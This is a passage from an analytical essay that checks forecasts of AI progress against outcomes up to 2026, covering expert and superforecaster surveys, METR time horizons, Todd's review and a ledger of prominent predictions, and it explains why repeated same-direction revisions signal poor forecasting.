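The experts gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the superforecasters did on every question. If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would make all four together about 65 times as probable as the superforecasters' forecasts would. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. For any single question, the ratio is only between 2 and 4.

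Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. A general reluctance to predict change therefore doesn't fully explain the forecasters' error about AI.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did far better than educated members of the public but no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule did well partly because some questions were about things that change slowly. Extending a trend predicts well only if the future resembles the past in relevant ways.

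METR's time horizons allow a similar check. Extending the trend that METR published in March 2025 by 20 months gives a horizon of about 7 hours for November 2026. In that month, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours on new tasks. This amounts to about 4.8 doublings, while the trend implied 2.9. The extended trend was far too low, but it was much closer than a forecast of no change.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of such forecasts. Benjamin Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and later joined the expert panel. He compared forecasts by several groups, including his own:

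| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon for 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

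Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Todd found that developments they predicted six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months. One of the most accurate forecasts was the scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers had considered extreme. Events have moved at 70–90% of its pace overall, although Anthropic's revenue in September 2026 was well above the scenario's figure for the largest AI company.

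Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a score can rise from a low level. If a test score has gone from 2% to 4%, the next equal step on his logarithmic scale is to 8%, not 6%.

The review has weaknesses. Todd marked his own forecasts and chose which ones to discuss, and companies work hard to improve their scores on well-known tests. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. They most clearly underestimated what AI systems can do and how much money they earn, which are only part of what AGI would change.

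The expert panel's more recent forecasts had the same problem. When the 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon for 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. If the 80% horizon is still a fifth of the 50% one, it was about 5.4 hours in November and will reach eight around January 2027.

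### Forecasts that came too early

A different choice of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows some of the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 five of its 11 had been due, and only one had come true. The four misses were all too early:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years.
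- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

These verdicts depend on the grading rules. The Ledger counted Hinton's forecast as correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows that Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, but it doesn't show whether AI had become better at reading scans, as he predicted.

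A verdict of "hit" or "miss" also doesn't show how confident the forecaster was or how large the error was. The one hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano at 8%, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he hadn't said that a win was probable. If something predicted for 2025 happens in 2026, the Ledger counts it as a miss, while Todd counts it as an error of one year. So Todd's view that company leaders were a little early is compatible with the Ledger's long list of misses.

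Some forecasts are too vague to grade. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes predictions each year in the *State of AI Report* and marks them a year later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that Benaich marked two of last year's ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong. The last of this year's nine predictions is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. OpenAI's president thinks AGI already exists, so in 2027 Benaich could defend almost any verdict.

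### What success on the smaller steps can establish

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. Suppose that such events really happen 40% of the time. We would expect four out of ten to happen instead of two, a difference that luck could easily produce, but luck would almost never produce 40 out of a hundred instead of 20.

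AGI will arrive once at most, so nobody can check the calibration of AGI forecasts across many outcomes. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another, though it can't establish that either one's probability was right. If one person gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 15%, its arrival by then would favour the first by 4 to 1, and its absence would favour the second by about 2 to 1.

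The tournament's results don't support trusting long-range forecasts from people who predict the smaller steps well. The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views about long-range risks were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the distant future as much as everyone else did, so we can't use their record to decide whose distant forecasts to believe.

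Forecasters were three years too late about FrontierMath, and their dates for AGI may also be too late if AGI will come from more of the progress that these tests measure. But if AGI needs a missing idea, AI could pass every current test years ahead of forecast without bringing AGI any closer. Forecasters in the 1960s gave dates that were too early, and anyone who had corrected for that error in 2022 by expecting slower progress would have done even worse than the superforecasters.

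The record of short-range forecasts counts against the strongest form of scepticism, which holds that AI progress cannot be predicted at all. Simple trends predicted the direction of progress from one year to the next, and a good part of its size. A sceptic can accept this and still deny that anyone knows how far the trend must continue to reach artificial general intelligence.

Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics even over short periods. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a very hard mathematical problem by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027. Forecasters had good data on how AI performed on hard problems with known answers, but they expected it to do much worse on unsolved ones than it did. The former Google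 chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted this progress, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Forecasting AGI similarly involves using test results to predict an ability that nobody has yet seen.

### Revisions that follow the news

The large jump in the survey came between 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027 within weeks of METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled. Forecasters should respond to news, but repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that the earlier forecasts were poor.

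This follows from the rules of probability. A forecaster's present probability for an event should equal the average of the probabilities that he or she expects to hold later:

P(AGI by 2040) today = expected value of P(AGI by 2040) next year

Someone who gives a 30% chance of AGI by a certain date, but expects to give 40% next year, already has a reason to give 40%. Good forecasters will still revise their numbers, often by a lot, but nobody should be able to predict the direction. One big revision can be a reasonable response to a surprise, but when researchers are surprised in the same direction year after year, they have probably been giving too little weight to each surprise.

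Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts of AGI have moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. On the forecasting site Metaculus, estimates for some definitions of AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five. Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between methods strengthens the case for earlier dates, because they consider the methods independent. But the people who answer surveys, trade in prediction markets and choose the inputs for models all watched the same AI systems improve. If those systems give a misleading impression of how close AGI is, every method will be wrong in the same direction.
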